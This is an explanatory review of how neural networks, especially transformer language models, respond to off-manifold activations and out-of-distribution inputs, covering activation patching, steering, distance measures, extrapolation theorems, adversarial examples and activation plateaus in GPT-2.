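# How neural networks respond to inputs and activations unlike those seen in training

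## What are natural activations, and when is an activation off the manifold?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, which its developers set by training it on examples. The examples cover only part of what the network could receive as input, and they produce only some of the internal states that it could take. Researchers have long studied what networks do with inputs unlike their training data, under the names of extrapolation and out-of-distribution generalisation. (An input is out of distribution if it is improbable under the distribution that the training inputs came from.)

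A newer form of the problem arises in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their answers. Researchers in this field often overwrite a network's internal state partway through a computation and observe how the output changes. Such an edit can create a state that no ordinary input produces and that never occurred in training. If the edited network then does something striking, the cause may be a mechanism that also operates in normal use, or it may be the strangeness of the state. To tell which, researchers need some account of which internal states are normal.

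### Activations and interventions

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each one, its embedding, to which it adds information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for every position, partly from information at earlier positions, and adds it to the vector already there:

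h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + update(ℓ+1)

This running vector is the residual stream. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at each position into a probability for every possible next token, which completes the forward pass. An activation is the vector at a given layer and position for a given input. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model family, each residual-stream activation has 4,096 entries. A natural activation is one that the unmodified network produces on an ordinary input.

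To intervene, a researcher replaces or changes an activation during the forward pass and lets the computation run on. In activation patching, all or part of the replacement comes from another input:

ĥ = (I − D)h + Dh′

Here h is the activation from the prompt under study, h′ is the activation from the other prompt, I is the identity matrix, and D is a diagonal matrix with ones at the coordinates to swap and zeros elsewhere. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general form that makes the swap after an invertible change of coordinates, so a researcher can exchange a direction that runs across many coordinates.

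Ablation removes a component's contribution c and puts a substitute c₀ in its place:

ĥ = h − c + c₀

The substitute may be zero, the component's average over many inputs, or a value sampled from some other input. Steering adds a fixed vector v at a chosen strength α:

ĥ = h + αv

The usual way to compute v is to average the activations over prompts that show some behaviour and subtract the average over prompts that do not (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026, *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*). Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) observed in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* that the added vector often needs to be at least as long as the activation itself.

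An addition of that size risks producing an unnatural activation. Patching can produce one too, even though every number it inserts comes from a natural activation. Grant and colleagues give an example in which the natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin. If patching combines the first coordinate of the natural point (r, 0) with the second coordinate of the natural point (0, r), the result is (r, r), which lies outside the disc, r√2 from its centre. According to their proof, enough patching of this kind will produce a point outside the natural region unless that region is a box whose sides are parallel to the coordinate axes.

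### Four meanings of "on the manifold"

Interpretability researchers would say that the patched point has left the manifold. In mathematics, a manifold is a space that looks flat up close, like a curve or the surface of a sphere. The activation manifold is, loosely, the region around which natural activations concentrate, and researchers often model it as a low-dimensional curved surface. In practice, they use "on the manifold" for at least four different standards.

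Exact reachability is the strictest definition of a natural activation. An activation passes if some actual prompt produces exactly that vector. Prompts are countable, so, as Mishra and colleagues note, the reachable activations are a countable set of points in a continuous space, with gaps everywhere between them. They also prove, under stated assumptions, that steered activations almost surely fall in these gaps. As a test for unusual activations, exact reachability rejects some ordinary ones and accepts some strange ones. A natural activation with random noise added in its ninth decimal place is almost surely unreachable, though it isn't unusual. A page of random characters produces a reachable activation that no normal document would produce.

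A less strict standard is how probable an activation is under the distribution of natural activations. We can't write this distribution down, but we can train a model of it. Luo and colleagues collected one billion residual-stream activations from web text and trained a diffusion model on them. This second network learns to predict the difference ε − z from the mixture (1 − t)z + tε, where z is an activation, ε is random noise and t is the proportion of noise. It generates new vectors that resemble activations by starting from pure noise and following its predictions backwards. The probability depends on the body of text, so an activation that is rare on web pages may be common on source code.

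Other researchers check whether an activation lies close to a fitted surface. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compress the activations to 64 dimensions by principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variance. They average the activations for each value of a concept, such as each day of the week, and draw a smooth curve, a cubic spline, through the averages. They steer by moving activations along this curve. For days of the week, only seven points on the curve come from data, and the rest are interpolated.

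The last standard is membership of the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains a set of points. In two dimensions, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around them. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, define interpolation as falling inside the hull of the training data, and argue that above about 100 dimensions a new sample almost surely falls outside it. This can happen even in two dimensions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) gives the example of a distribution concentrated on a curved boundary, where every sampled point lies outside the hull of the others. The result may differ inside trained networks. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, found that most test samples fell within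 the hull of the training samples in the last hidden layer of several typical networks. The same study found that other measures of closeness to the training set correlated better with accuracy than hull membership did, which is a reason not to rely on the hull to judge whether an activation is on or off the manifold.

### Seven days on a circle

The days of the week are a convenient test case because language models arrange them roughly in a circle. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, place day number k at the point (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7), which spaces the seven days evenly around a circle of radius 1. If Monday is day 0 and Thursday is day 3, the angle between them is 3 × 360/7, or about 154 degrees.

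Adding a growing multiple of the vector "Thursday minus Monday" to the point for Monday moves it in a straight line towards Thursday. The midpoint of a straight line between two points on a unit circle has radius cos(θ/2), where θ is the angle between them. Here that is cos 77°, or about 0.22, so the midpoint is close to the centre, which doesn't represent any day. The path along the circle is longer (2.69 against 1.95), but it keeps a radius of 1 and passes through Tuesday and Wednesday.

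Suppose seven prompts produce exactly the seven points. We count a point as probable if it lies within 0.1 of a day's point, and as near the circle if it lies within 0.1 of the circle. The four standards then disagree as follows.

| Point | Reachable | Probable | Near the circle | In the hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Tuesday, pushed outwards by 0.01 | no | yes | yes | no |
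| On the circle, halfway from Tuesday to Wednesday | no | no | yes | no |
| Midpoint of the line from Monday to Thursday | no | no | no | yes |

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, took short excerpts of web text that end in a weekday and projected Llama-3.1-8B's activations onto the plane of the weekday circle. The scatter around each day's average was about 0.65 of the circle's radius, while the averages of neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. Some ordinary sentences must therefore produce activations that fall well inside the circle or between two days in that plane, though whether an activation is natural also depends on the other 4,094 dimensions.

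### Measures of distance

Researchers who want a number for how far an intervention has strayed mostly choose among six. The circle shows what several of them miss.

- L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line length of the change, ‖ĥ − h‖, and it ignores direction: the midpoint above lies 0.97 from Monday, closer than the perfectly natural Wednesday at 1.56.
- Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and it ignores length, so that the midpoint scores a perfect 1 against the point on the circle directly outwards from it.
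- The norm ratio, ‖ĥ‖/‖h‖, has the opposite blind spot: it falls to 0.22 at the midpoint but stays at exactly 1 for the empty place between Tuesday and Wednesday.
- Mahalanobis distance, √((h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)), measures how far an activation lies from the mean μ in units of the natural spread in each direction, given by the covariance matrix Σ, and it misses any hollow in the data: the empty centre of the circle scores 0, the best possible value, and every actual day scores 1.41.
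- Earth Mover's Distance is the least average distance over which one must move the points of one set to turn it into another, and because it averages over whole sets, a handful of extreme activations can disappear in it.
- Fréchet distance compares two sets through their means and covariances, ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½), and it misses every other difference: a round Gaussian cloud with the right mean and spread is at distance 0 from the seven days.

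An activation's distance to its nearest natural neighbours would identify a point in the hollow centre as off the manifold, provided there are enough natural activations to compare it with. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure on synthetic surfaces.

For the two measures that compare sets, the raw value means little without a floor, which is the distance between two samples of natural activations. Grant and colleagues therefore report the Earth Mover's Distance from natural to natural activations beside the distance from natural to edited ones. Luo and colleagues describe their generated activations as nearly indistinguishable from real ones, and they look that way in a plot of the top two principal components, but their Fréchet distances are well above the floor. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama, their largest diffusion model scored 0.53, compared with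 a floor of 0.22 and a score of 1.99 for reconstructions by a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a model that rebuilds activations from a small number of active features. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the diffusion model scored 5.93, much closer to the SAE's 6.91 than to the floor of 2.60.

### How well the manifold picture fits

The best evidence for curved structure comes from single concepts. Engels and colleagues grouped an SAE's feature directions by cosine similarity and rebuilt activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2 small, they found days, months and years of the twentieth century arranged in order around circles, and in Mistral 7B they found the same for days and months. To test whether the circle matters to the computation, they used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", changed only the position on the circle, and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers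 of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this had nearly the same effect as patching the whole layer.

The paper reports two limits to this result. GPT-2 has the circles but solves only 8 of the 49 weekday problems (Mistral solves 31), so having the circles doesn't guarantee that a model can calculate with them. The paper also found few other interpretable multi-dimensional shapes among 1,000 groups of features, and could not determine why.

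*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) offers a reason why curves should appear. Much of what one layer passes to the next goes through linear operations. If a quantity lay along a straight line, a linear operation could recover the quantity but not its square. If the line curves through extra dimensions, a linear operation can recover some nonlinear functions of the quantity too. The paper's theory assumes that the values of a concept match its directions in activation space continuously and one-to-one, and that cosine similarity falls with conceptual distance for values close together. Under these assumptions, length along the curve is proportional to conceptual distance, but cosine similarity between far-apart points is not guaranteed to reflect that distance.

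Their data fit reasonably well. Years in GPT-2 lie along a curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99. The weekday and month "circles" in Mistral 7B also bend through a third dimension, which the usual two-dimensional plots don't show. However, two of their main examples, colours and calendar dates, come from a commercial text-embedding model, so they are weaker evidence about the residual stream of a language model. Wurgaft and colleagues also report that distance along the fitted curve predicts how much the model's natural output distributions differ better than straight-line distance does. The correlations are 0.99 for weekdays and 0.999 for ages, compared with 0.89 and 0.36 for straight-line distance. They measured this at layer 28 of 32, where activations are already close to the output.

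Some of the evidence for curvature is weaker than it looks. Raval and colleagues compare the shortest path through a learned geometry with the straight-line distance, and take ratios far above 1 as evidence that activation space is curved. For days of the week spaced evenly around a circle, the ratio from Monday to Thursday would be 1.38. But they measure the straight-line distance in an autoencoder's compressed code and the path length in the geometry of its decoded output, so a decoder that stretched its code threefold would give a ratio of 3 even on flat data. Their geometry also lengthens paths wherever the decoders in their ensemble disagree, so the ratio reflects uncertainty as well as curvature.

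It is harder to tell whether any activations lie between the points. Engels and colleagues saw the days cluster at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between them, but found that adding "very early" or "very late" moved a day towards its neighbours, which suggested a continuous representation of time. Gupta and colleagues repeated the test with 22 clock times and found shifts of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" produced shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day along the circle changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a change of the same length in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours. Uncertainty between two days moved activations towards the centre, but they stayed in line with one day or the other.

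Gupta and colleagues then replaced the weekday in each web excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average over the seven versions, which removes whatever the context adds equally to every day. The scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the radius, leaving seven separate clusters, so for weekdays the fitted circle is mostly interpolation. This does little to undermine the theory of Modell and colleagues, which predicts seven separate points for a concept with seven values. Colour or temperature would be a fairer test of continuity, but Gupta and colleagues leave such concepts to later work.

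The most direct challenge to the manifold hypothesis concerns token embeddings, the network's input layer. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested the embedding tables of four models. If the embeddings lie on a smooth surface of dimension d, the number of tokens within radius r of a given token grows roughly as r to the power d, so a log-log plot of that number against r is roughly a straight line with slope d. A sharp change in slope is evidence against such a surface. Their test rejected the hypothesis at 68 of 50,257 tokens in GPT-2, 33 of 32,016 in Llemma 7B, 40 of 32,016 in Mistral 7B and 54 of 50,254 in Pythia 6.9B.

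That is about one token in a thousand. A single genuine failure is enough to refute a claim about the whole table, but some of these failures could be false positives. At the threshold used, a p-value of 0.001, chance alone would flag about 50 tokens in GPT-2 and 32 in Mistral without a correction for testing every token. The paper states that its reported p-values allow for multiple testing. Its other finding does not depend on the threshold. The estimated dimension around a token varies enormously, with a lower quartile of 20 and an upper quartile of 531 in GPT-2, whereas a single manifold would have the same dimension throughout. The paper acknowledges that a rejection can also mean that the surface is smooth but very sharply curved.

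These results and the circles are compatible because they describe different objects. Robinson and colleagues examined a fixed table of single-token vectors before any layer has acted on them. They prove that irregularities in the table can persist into the output of a generic transformer, but this does not settle what shape one concept takes in a middle layer. The circles appear only after a researcher has picked a concept, a layer and a few dimensions to look at. Neither body of work supports the idea that all natural activations lie on one smooth surface. "Off-manifold" is safest as shorthand for lying outside the region where natural activations concentrate, with the layer, body of text and measure specified.

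## What do networks do with inputs far from their training data?

Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce the loss, which measures the network's error on the training examples. The loss does not depend on the network's outputs for other inputs, so two networks can have the same training loss and give completely different answers outside the training data.

Suppose the training inputs all lie between 0 and 1 and the correct output is y = x. The function

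f(x) = x + c · max(0, x − 1)

has zero loss whatever the value of c, because the second term is zero throughout the training range. At x = 10 the output is 10 + 9c, which could be any number. The second term is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common building block of neural networks that passes positive values through and replaces negative ones with zero. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each parameter in proportion to its effect on the loss. Here c has no effect, so gradient descent leaves it at its random starting value. Weight decay, a common addition that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, would bring c down towards zero. The data don't favour either outcome, and the training procedure decides between them.

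Something similar happens to rare tokens in language models. Developers usually fix the vocabulary before they train the model, so some tokens may hardly ever appear in the training text. The embedding of such a token gets very few updates from its use as an input, so it may stay close to its random starting value. People call these under-trained tokens "glitch tokens". Rumbelow and Watkins wrote about them in a 2023 blog post, *SolidGoldMagikarp*, and *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) is about detecting them automatically. Anyone can type a glitch token, so text input can produce exactly these activations, even though training never prepared the later layers for them.

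Choosing an architecture that seems likely to keep outputs bounded doesn't remove the ambiguity. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, which prevents the result from growing with the input. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) nevertheless constructs a network with layer normalisation that can reproduce a linear function exactly. If the training data are linear, that unbounded function is one of the minimisers of the loss. To predict what a trained network does far from its data, we need to know which minimiser training reaches.

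### Confidence along a ray

For networks built from ReLUs, one result holds however they were trained. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, consider classifiers that output one score, or logit, per class. The softmax function turns the logits f₁, …, f_K into probabilities:

p_k = exp(f_k) / Σ_r exp(f_r)

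For any input, each ReLU unit is either on, passing its value through, or off. If we fix the pattern of on and off units, every remaining operation is affine (a linear map plus a constant), so the network reduces to f(z) = Vz + a for some matrix V and vector a. The inputs that share a pattern form a convex region, so the straight line between any two of them stays inside the region. A network with N ReLU units has at most 2^N patterns, so there are finitely many regions.

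Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing factor α, which traces a ray from the origin. Once the ray leaves a region it can't come back, because convexity would put all the points in between inside the region too. With finitely many regions to cross, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on,

f(αx) = αVx + a

and each logit grows or falls in a straight line. Let v_k be the row of V for class k, and suppose that class k has the largest slope, v_k·x. Its probability is

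p_k = 1 / (1 + Σ_{l≠k} exp(−α(v_k − v_l)·x + a_l − a_k))

Every exponent goes to minus infinity as α grows, so p_k tends to 1. Under the stated condition that V has no two identical rows in any region, two classes can tie for the largest slope only in a set of directions with measure zero.

A classifier with two classes and one input shows how quickly confidence can grow as inputs move away from the training data. If the difference between the logits is 2x − 1, the probability of the favoured class is 1/(1 + exp(−(2x − 1))). This probability is 0.73 at x = 1. At x = 10 it is within about six parts in a billion of 1, even if the network never saw an input above 1 in training. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant to make a classifier less confident, only makes the probability approach 1 at larger values of x. With a temperature of 10, the probability is 0.87 at x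 = 10 and almost 1 at x = 100.

Hein and colleagues tested the prediction by multiplying random noise images until the classifier reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and between 8.1 and 28.1 for three classifiers of colour photographs. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to images, whose pixel values cannot exceed 1. Still, when the researchers projected the enlarged noise back into the permitted range, the networks gave more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of the images. Training the networks to be unsure about noise raised the required factor from 8.1 to 45.3 on one dataset and left it at 9.9 on another.

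How a network behaves far from its training data depends more on its architecture than on learning in general. In a radial basis function network, each unit responds to the distance between the input and a training example, and its response shrinks toward zero as that distance grows. All the logits then approach zero, and Hein and colleagues prove that the probabilities become nearly equal.

### Straight lines and constant guesses

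The ray argument shows that a ReLU network eventually becomes affine, but it doesn't determine how far out this happens or which straight line the network follows. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, partly answer these questions for networks trained by gradient descent. Their theorem covers a two-layer ReLU network trained with squared error in the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealised setting where the network is infinitely wide and the training steps are infinitesimally small. At distance t along a direction v, the network's slope differs from a constant β_v by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

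In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, predictions became nearly linear almost immediately outside the training range. A straight line fitted to the predictions there had an R² (the share of variance explained) above 0.99. Such networks therefore failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions, which they had learned well inside the range.

A linear target is easier to extrapolate, but the network may still get the slope wrong. A ReLU network can have different slopes in opposite directions, so examples on one side of the origin don't determine its slope on the other. Xu and colleagues prove that the idealised network recovers a linear function if it has enough training data covering every direction. When they restricted some coordinates to positive values or held one coordinate fixed, the error outside the training data was much larger. Extrapolation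 also depends on the type of unit. Networks built from tanh units could extrapolate a tanh function, given a wide enough training range, but not the other functions tested.

A different pattern appeared in image classifiers. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that predictions often drift towards a single constant as inputs become less like the training data. The constant is close to the best guess that a network could make without seeing the input at all:

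f* = argmin_f (1/N) Σ_i L(f, y_i)

where L is the loss and y_i are the N training labels. For a classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, f* gives the frequency of each class in the training set. With squared error, it is the average label.

They tested this on eight datasets, with shifts such as blurred photographs, sketches in place of photographs, and reviews by new customers. To measure each shift, they trained a small classifier to tell the new inputs from the training inputs. The easier it was to tell them apart, the closer the network's predictions tended to be to f*. Some networks predicted a variance along with an average, and the variance rose on unfamiliar inputs. This is evidence against the simple explanation that all outputs shrink.

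In the proposed mechanism, a trained layer's weights respond strongly to a small number of directions, and the activations from training inputs lie mostly along them. Activations from unfamiliar inputs overlap less with these directions, so the signal weakens from layer to layer. The output then depends mainly on the biases, the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. When Kang and colleagues set a late activation to zero in digit and object classifiers, the biases alone produced an output close to f*.

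Whether this constant guess is cautious depends on the loss. Suppose a network must name one of ten equally common classes, earning 1 point for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Always naming the same class scores 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average, so the best constant guess is to abstain. Networks trained to predict the score abstained more often as the images became noisier. Ordinary classifiers almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct label in their training data.

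In one exception, setting scattered pixels to extreme values in photographs of faces moved a network's age estimates away from the constant and towards higher ages, although blurring the same photographs moved them towards it. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network may have treated the rough texture as wrinkles. The evidence from text is also weaker than the summary of eight datasets implies, because it comes from one dataset of Amazon reviews. To make the shift larger, Kang and colleagues kept only the new reviews that the model had misclassified. Models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could have moved the average prediction towards the constant.

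The same network can drift towards a constant guess on unfamiliar inputs of ordinary size and grow more confident as those inputs are scaled up. In the affine form αVx + a, Kang and colleagues describe inputs of ordinary size for which Vx is small, so a largely determines the output. Hein and colleagues let α grow until αVx dominates, even if Vx is small. If the logit difference between two classes in some unfamiliar direction is 0.1α, the probability of the favoured class is 0.52 at α = 1, close to an even guess, and 0.99995 at α = 100. The linear extrapolation that Xu and colleagues found also concerns inputs moving outwards along a fixed direction.

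A network's output is more likely to revert to a constant when an input has normal magnitude but unfamiliar content, and to grow linearly when the input has unusual magnitude and nothing in the network limits its size. The degree of unfamiliarity isn't enough to predict the outcome, because an unfamiliar input that happens to align with the directions a layer responds to can produce a strong and confident answer.

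### Normalisation and transformers

Those results predate 2025 and mostly concern small networks and image classifiers. A transformer's user can't multiply a token's embedding by 100, so large magnitudes arise mainly when a researcher edits an activation. Transformers also use layer normalisation or a similar operation throughout, so the affine-ray theorem doesn't apply to them.

Ziomek and colleagues proved that a single layer normalisation anywhere in an infinitely wide, fully connected ReLU network keeps its expected output bounded after gradient descent. In this setting, the average prediction over random starting values is

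f(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y

where y holds the n training targets, K describes how strongly training on each example affects the prediction on every other, and k(x) does the same for the new input. Without normalisation, the entries of k(x) can grow without limit as x grows. Normalisation keeps each of them below a constant C. The length of k(x) is then at most C√n, the length of y is at most √n · max|y|, and multiplying by K⁻¹ stretches a vector by at most 1/λ, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of K. Together these give |f(x)| ≤ Cn · max|y| / λ for every possible input. (The formula in the paper grows only with the square root of max|y|. This can't be right in general, since doubling the targets doubles the prediction, but the conclusion that the output is bounded survives.)

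In experiments, small ReLU networks without normalisation extrapolated in a straight line beyond their training data, while the outputs of networks with normalisation soon levelled off. Levelling off helped in a test on proteins larger than any in the training set, where networks with normalisation reached an R² of 0.50, compared with 0.31 for those without. But bounded outputs can still be wrong, and networks without normalisation would do better on data with a real linear trend.

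Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, tested transformers more directly. They trained 12-layer models from scratch on a regression task. Each prompt listed inputs and outputs of an unknown polynomial, followed by a new input whose output the model had to predict. The polynomial's coefficients lay between −1 and 1 during training and between −σ and σ during testing, where σ was increased to widen the range. Ordinary least squares solves the task exactly at any σ, because the examples determine the polynomial. The table gives the mean squared error for polynomials of degree one. For comparison, the last row gives the error from always answering zero, 4σ²/9. Zero is the best constant guess on the training distribution.

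| | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 3 | σ = 5 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 4.29 | 27.06 |
| Transformer trained without final normalisation | 0.000004 | 0.025 | 0.63 | 5.11 | 35.98 |
| Always answering zero | 0.44 | 1.78 | 4.00 | 11.11 | 44.44 |

The transformers had learned something that works very well within the training range but poorly outside it. When Naim and colleagues increased the inputs instead of the coefficients, the predictions levelled off at a fixed upper or lower limit, whatever the examples in the prompt. Neither of the older accounts describes this failure. The limit is constant, but it isn't the average we would expect if the transformers reverted to the best constant guess.

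There is a limit because the final normalisation confines the last activation to a bounded set, and a continuous function takes bounded values on such a set. Language models usually normalise before they compute their logits, so scaling up an activation can't make the logits grow without limit, although the models' confidence can still come very close to 1. The normalisations inside the network do not bound the residual stream, because they rescale only what each layer reads from it.

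However, the limit isn't the main cause of the errors, since models trained without the final normalisation did about as badly. Deleting the normalisation from an already trained model raised the error at σ = 1 from almost zero to 434, because the later computation had learned to work with normalised activations. A model trained without normalisation does just as well within the training range, so the deletion result doesn't show that the task requires it.

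Naim and colleagues also blame attention, the operation that moves information between positions. As the new input moved out of range, the first layer's attention narrowed until it was effectively using about 1.8 positions. This part of the explanation is less convincing, because spreading the attention more evenly did not help, whether the change was made after training or from the start. They also measured the narrowing with unusual inputs, while the errors in the table come from unusual coefficients. All of this work is on small models that predict numbers, so it shows what can go wrong in a pretrained language model but not how such a model actually behaves.

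### Adversarial examples on and off the manifold

An input can be close to the training data in ordinary distance and still be unlike it. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, usually by an automated search, so that a network misclassifies it. In the tests by Kang and colleagues, adversarial images of digits were another exception to the drift towards a constant. They produced larger internal activations than normal digits did, possibly because the search finds changes that line up with the network's weights. An activation edit optimised for its effect may resemble this case more than it resembles random noise.

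Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, asked whether adversarial examples leave the manifold of natural images. To know the manifold exactly, they built a dataset by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts. They then searched for adversarial examples in two ways. A regular attack could change any pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. An on-manifold attack could change only the settings that generate the letter, such as its rotation, so the result was always a possible letter. The true manifold is unknown for handwritten characters, clothes and faces, so they trained generative networks to approximate it.

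Regular adversarial examples left the manifold almost at right angles, and the nearest point on the manifold was nearly always the original image. On-manifold adversarial examples also existed but were harder to find. Their changes to the image looked meaningful, such as removing the tail from an 8.

A completely random change to a letter image would also leave the manifold at nearly a right angle. Each image has 784 pixels, but only six settings vary once the font and letter are fixed, so on average less than 1% of the random change's squared length would lie along the manifold. The right angle therefore reflects how few of the space's dimensions the manifold occupies, and doesn't by itself explain why adversarial changes fool the network when most random ones don't.

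Stutz and colleagues trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. With more images, the networks made fewer errors on new letters and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, which suggests that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary errors found by a search. More images barely changed the success rate of regular attacks, which move inputs a short distance away from natural images, unless training also included adversarial examples.

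## How do language models respond when an activation is moved slightly?

A large random change to one of a pretrained language model's early activations can have little effect on its output. Beyond a certain size, further increases in the change alter the output quickly. *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) described this pattern in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model whose residual stream has 768 dimensions. Other researchers have since found it in models with up to 9 billion parameters. Its cause is less certain, and some of the early evidence turned out to depend on how the experimenters measured the changes and chose their directions.

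### The basic experiment

Heimersheim and Mendel gave GPT-2 small ten tokens of web text and recorded the residual stream at the last position, after the first layer. They then turned this activation a towards a random direction while keeping its length fixed:

a(θ) = cos θ · a + sin θ · ‖a‖ · u

where u is a unit vector at right angles to a. They put a(θ) in place of a, let the remaining layers run, and compared the model's new prediction for the next token with its original one. Their main measure was the KL divergence,

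KL = Σ_k p_k log(p_k / q_k)

where p_k and q_k are the probabilities of token k before and after the change. It is zero when the two predictions are identical.

The KL divergence barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees, and then it rose. A 40-degree turn is a large change, since it displaces the activation by 2 sin 20°, or 68% of its own length. Heimersheim and Mendel called this flat stretch around a natural activation an activation plateau. They found no plateau when they started from random vectors drawn from a normal distribution fitted to natural activations.

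Some of the flatness comes from the KL divergence itself, since the curve would look flat at first even if the logits responded linearly. Suppose two tokens are equally likely and a perturbation changes the difference between their logits by s. The KL divergence is then log cosh(s/2), which is about s²/8 when s is small. It is 0.00125 at s = 0.1 and 0.12 at s = 1, so making the change ten times as large makes the KL divergence nearly a hundred times as large.

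Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, found a step-like KL curve even when they changed the activation just before the model computes its logits, where no layers remain to dampen the change. They therefore measured the L2 distance between the original and perturbed activations after the last layer instead. Near a natural activation, this distance grows slowly and linearly at first, then rises sharply. Perturbations from natural starting points still had to be longer than those from random ones before the distance reached a fixed threshold, so the contrast that Heimersheim and Mendel reported isn't only a product of their measure.

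### Why a network might correct small errors

Heimersheim and Mendel looked for plateaus because of a theory about superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "the text is in French", that the network represents as a direction in activation space. If feature i has strength f_i and unit direction d_i, the activation is roughly the sum of f_i d_i over all features. A later layer can read feature j by projecting the activation onto d_j:

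d_j · a = f_j + Σ_{i≠j} f_i (d_i · d_j)

The second term is interference. It would be zero if all the directions were at right angles to each other, but a 768-dimensional space can hold only 768 such directions. Two random directions in that space typically overlap by about 1/√768, or 0.036. Thirty active features of strength 1 would then add interference of about 0.036 × √30, or 0.2, to the reading of any other feature.

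If a layer computed new features from these readings without first removing the errors, the errors would pass to the next layer and could grow. A layer that ignored every reading below 0.5, for example, would remove most of the errors. It would also remove most of the effect of a random perturbation, because a random change of length 1 changes each reading by only about 0.036. A change of length 1 along a single feature adds 1 to that feature's reading, so the layer would pass it on.

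Heimersheim and Mendel predicted from this theory that small perturbations to natural activations would barely change the output, and that a smaller perturbation would be enough to change it if the perturbation pointed along a feature.

The plateaus are consistent with the first prediction, but other explanations could also fit them. One commenter on the post argued that the results would follow even without superposition, as long as the model behaves correctly and represents features as directions. Heimersheim replied that the results still seemed to require some kind of error correction, though not necessarily the kind the theory proposes. The post also raises a simpler possibility, that GPT-2 behaves strangely on activations unlike those it normally produces. This would explain why there are no plateaus around random vectors, but not why the plateaus around natural activations are as wide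 as they are.

Most of the evidence for the second prediction has not held up. GPT-2's true features are unknown, so Heimersheim and Mendel moved each activation towards an activation from another prompt, assuming that the difference between the two consists of a limited number of features. The output changed earlier than when they moved the activation towards a random vector.

In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) pointed out that moving an activation a towards a target a′ gives (1 − t)a + ta′, which removes part of a as well as adding part of a′. They instead moved a along the difference between two other activations. Across 2 million tokens, these differences had almost the same effect as differences between two random vectors with matching mean and covariance. Heimersheim has since added a note to the original post saying he is less confident in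 its result on directions.

Subtracting the original activation may not be the whole explanation, since moving towards a random target subtracts it too. Perhaps the output changes fastest when coherent content from another prompt replaces the original content, and neither removing the old content nor adding the new is enough alone.

### Pure directions and mixtures

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether language models preserve individual features and suppress everything else. If they do, they should respond more readily to a pure feature direction than to a mixture of two such directions.

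They computed candidate feature directions by subtracting average activations for matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". For each pair of directions, they measured how far they had to turn an activation before the response at the second-to-last layer crossed a threshold, first along each direction alone and then along mixtures. Rescale the measurements so that each pure direction crosses the threshold at length 1, and let x and y be the amounts of the two directions in a mixture that just crosses it. Their model of the boundary is

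x^p + y^p = 1

With p = 2, the boundary is part of a circle, so a mixture reaches it at the same length as a pure direction. As p grows, the boundary approaches a square, in which each direction has a separate threshold. An even mixture reaches the boundary at 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times the length of a pure direction, a factor that rises from 1 at p = 2 towards 1.41 as p increases.

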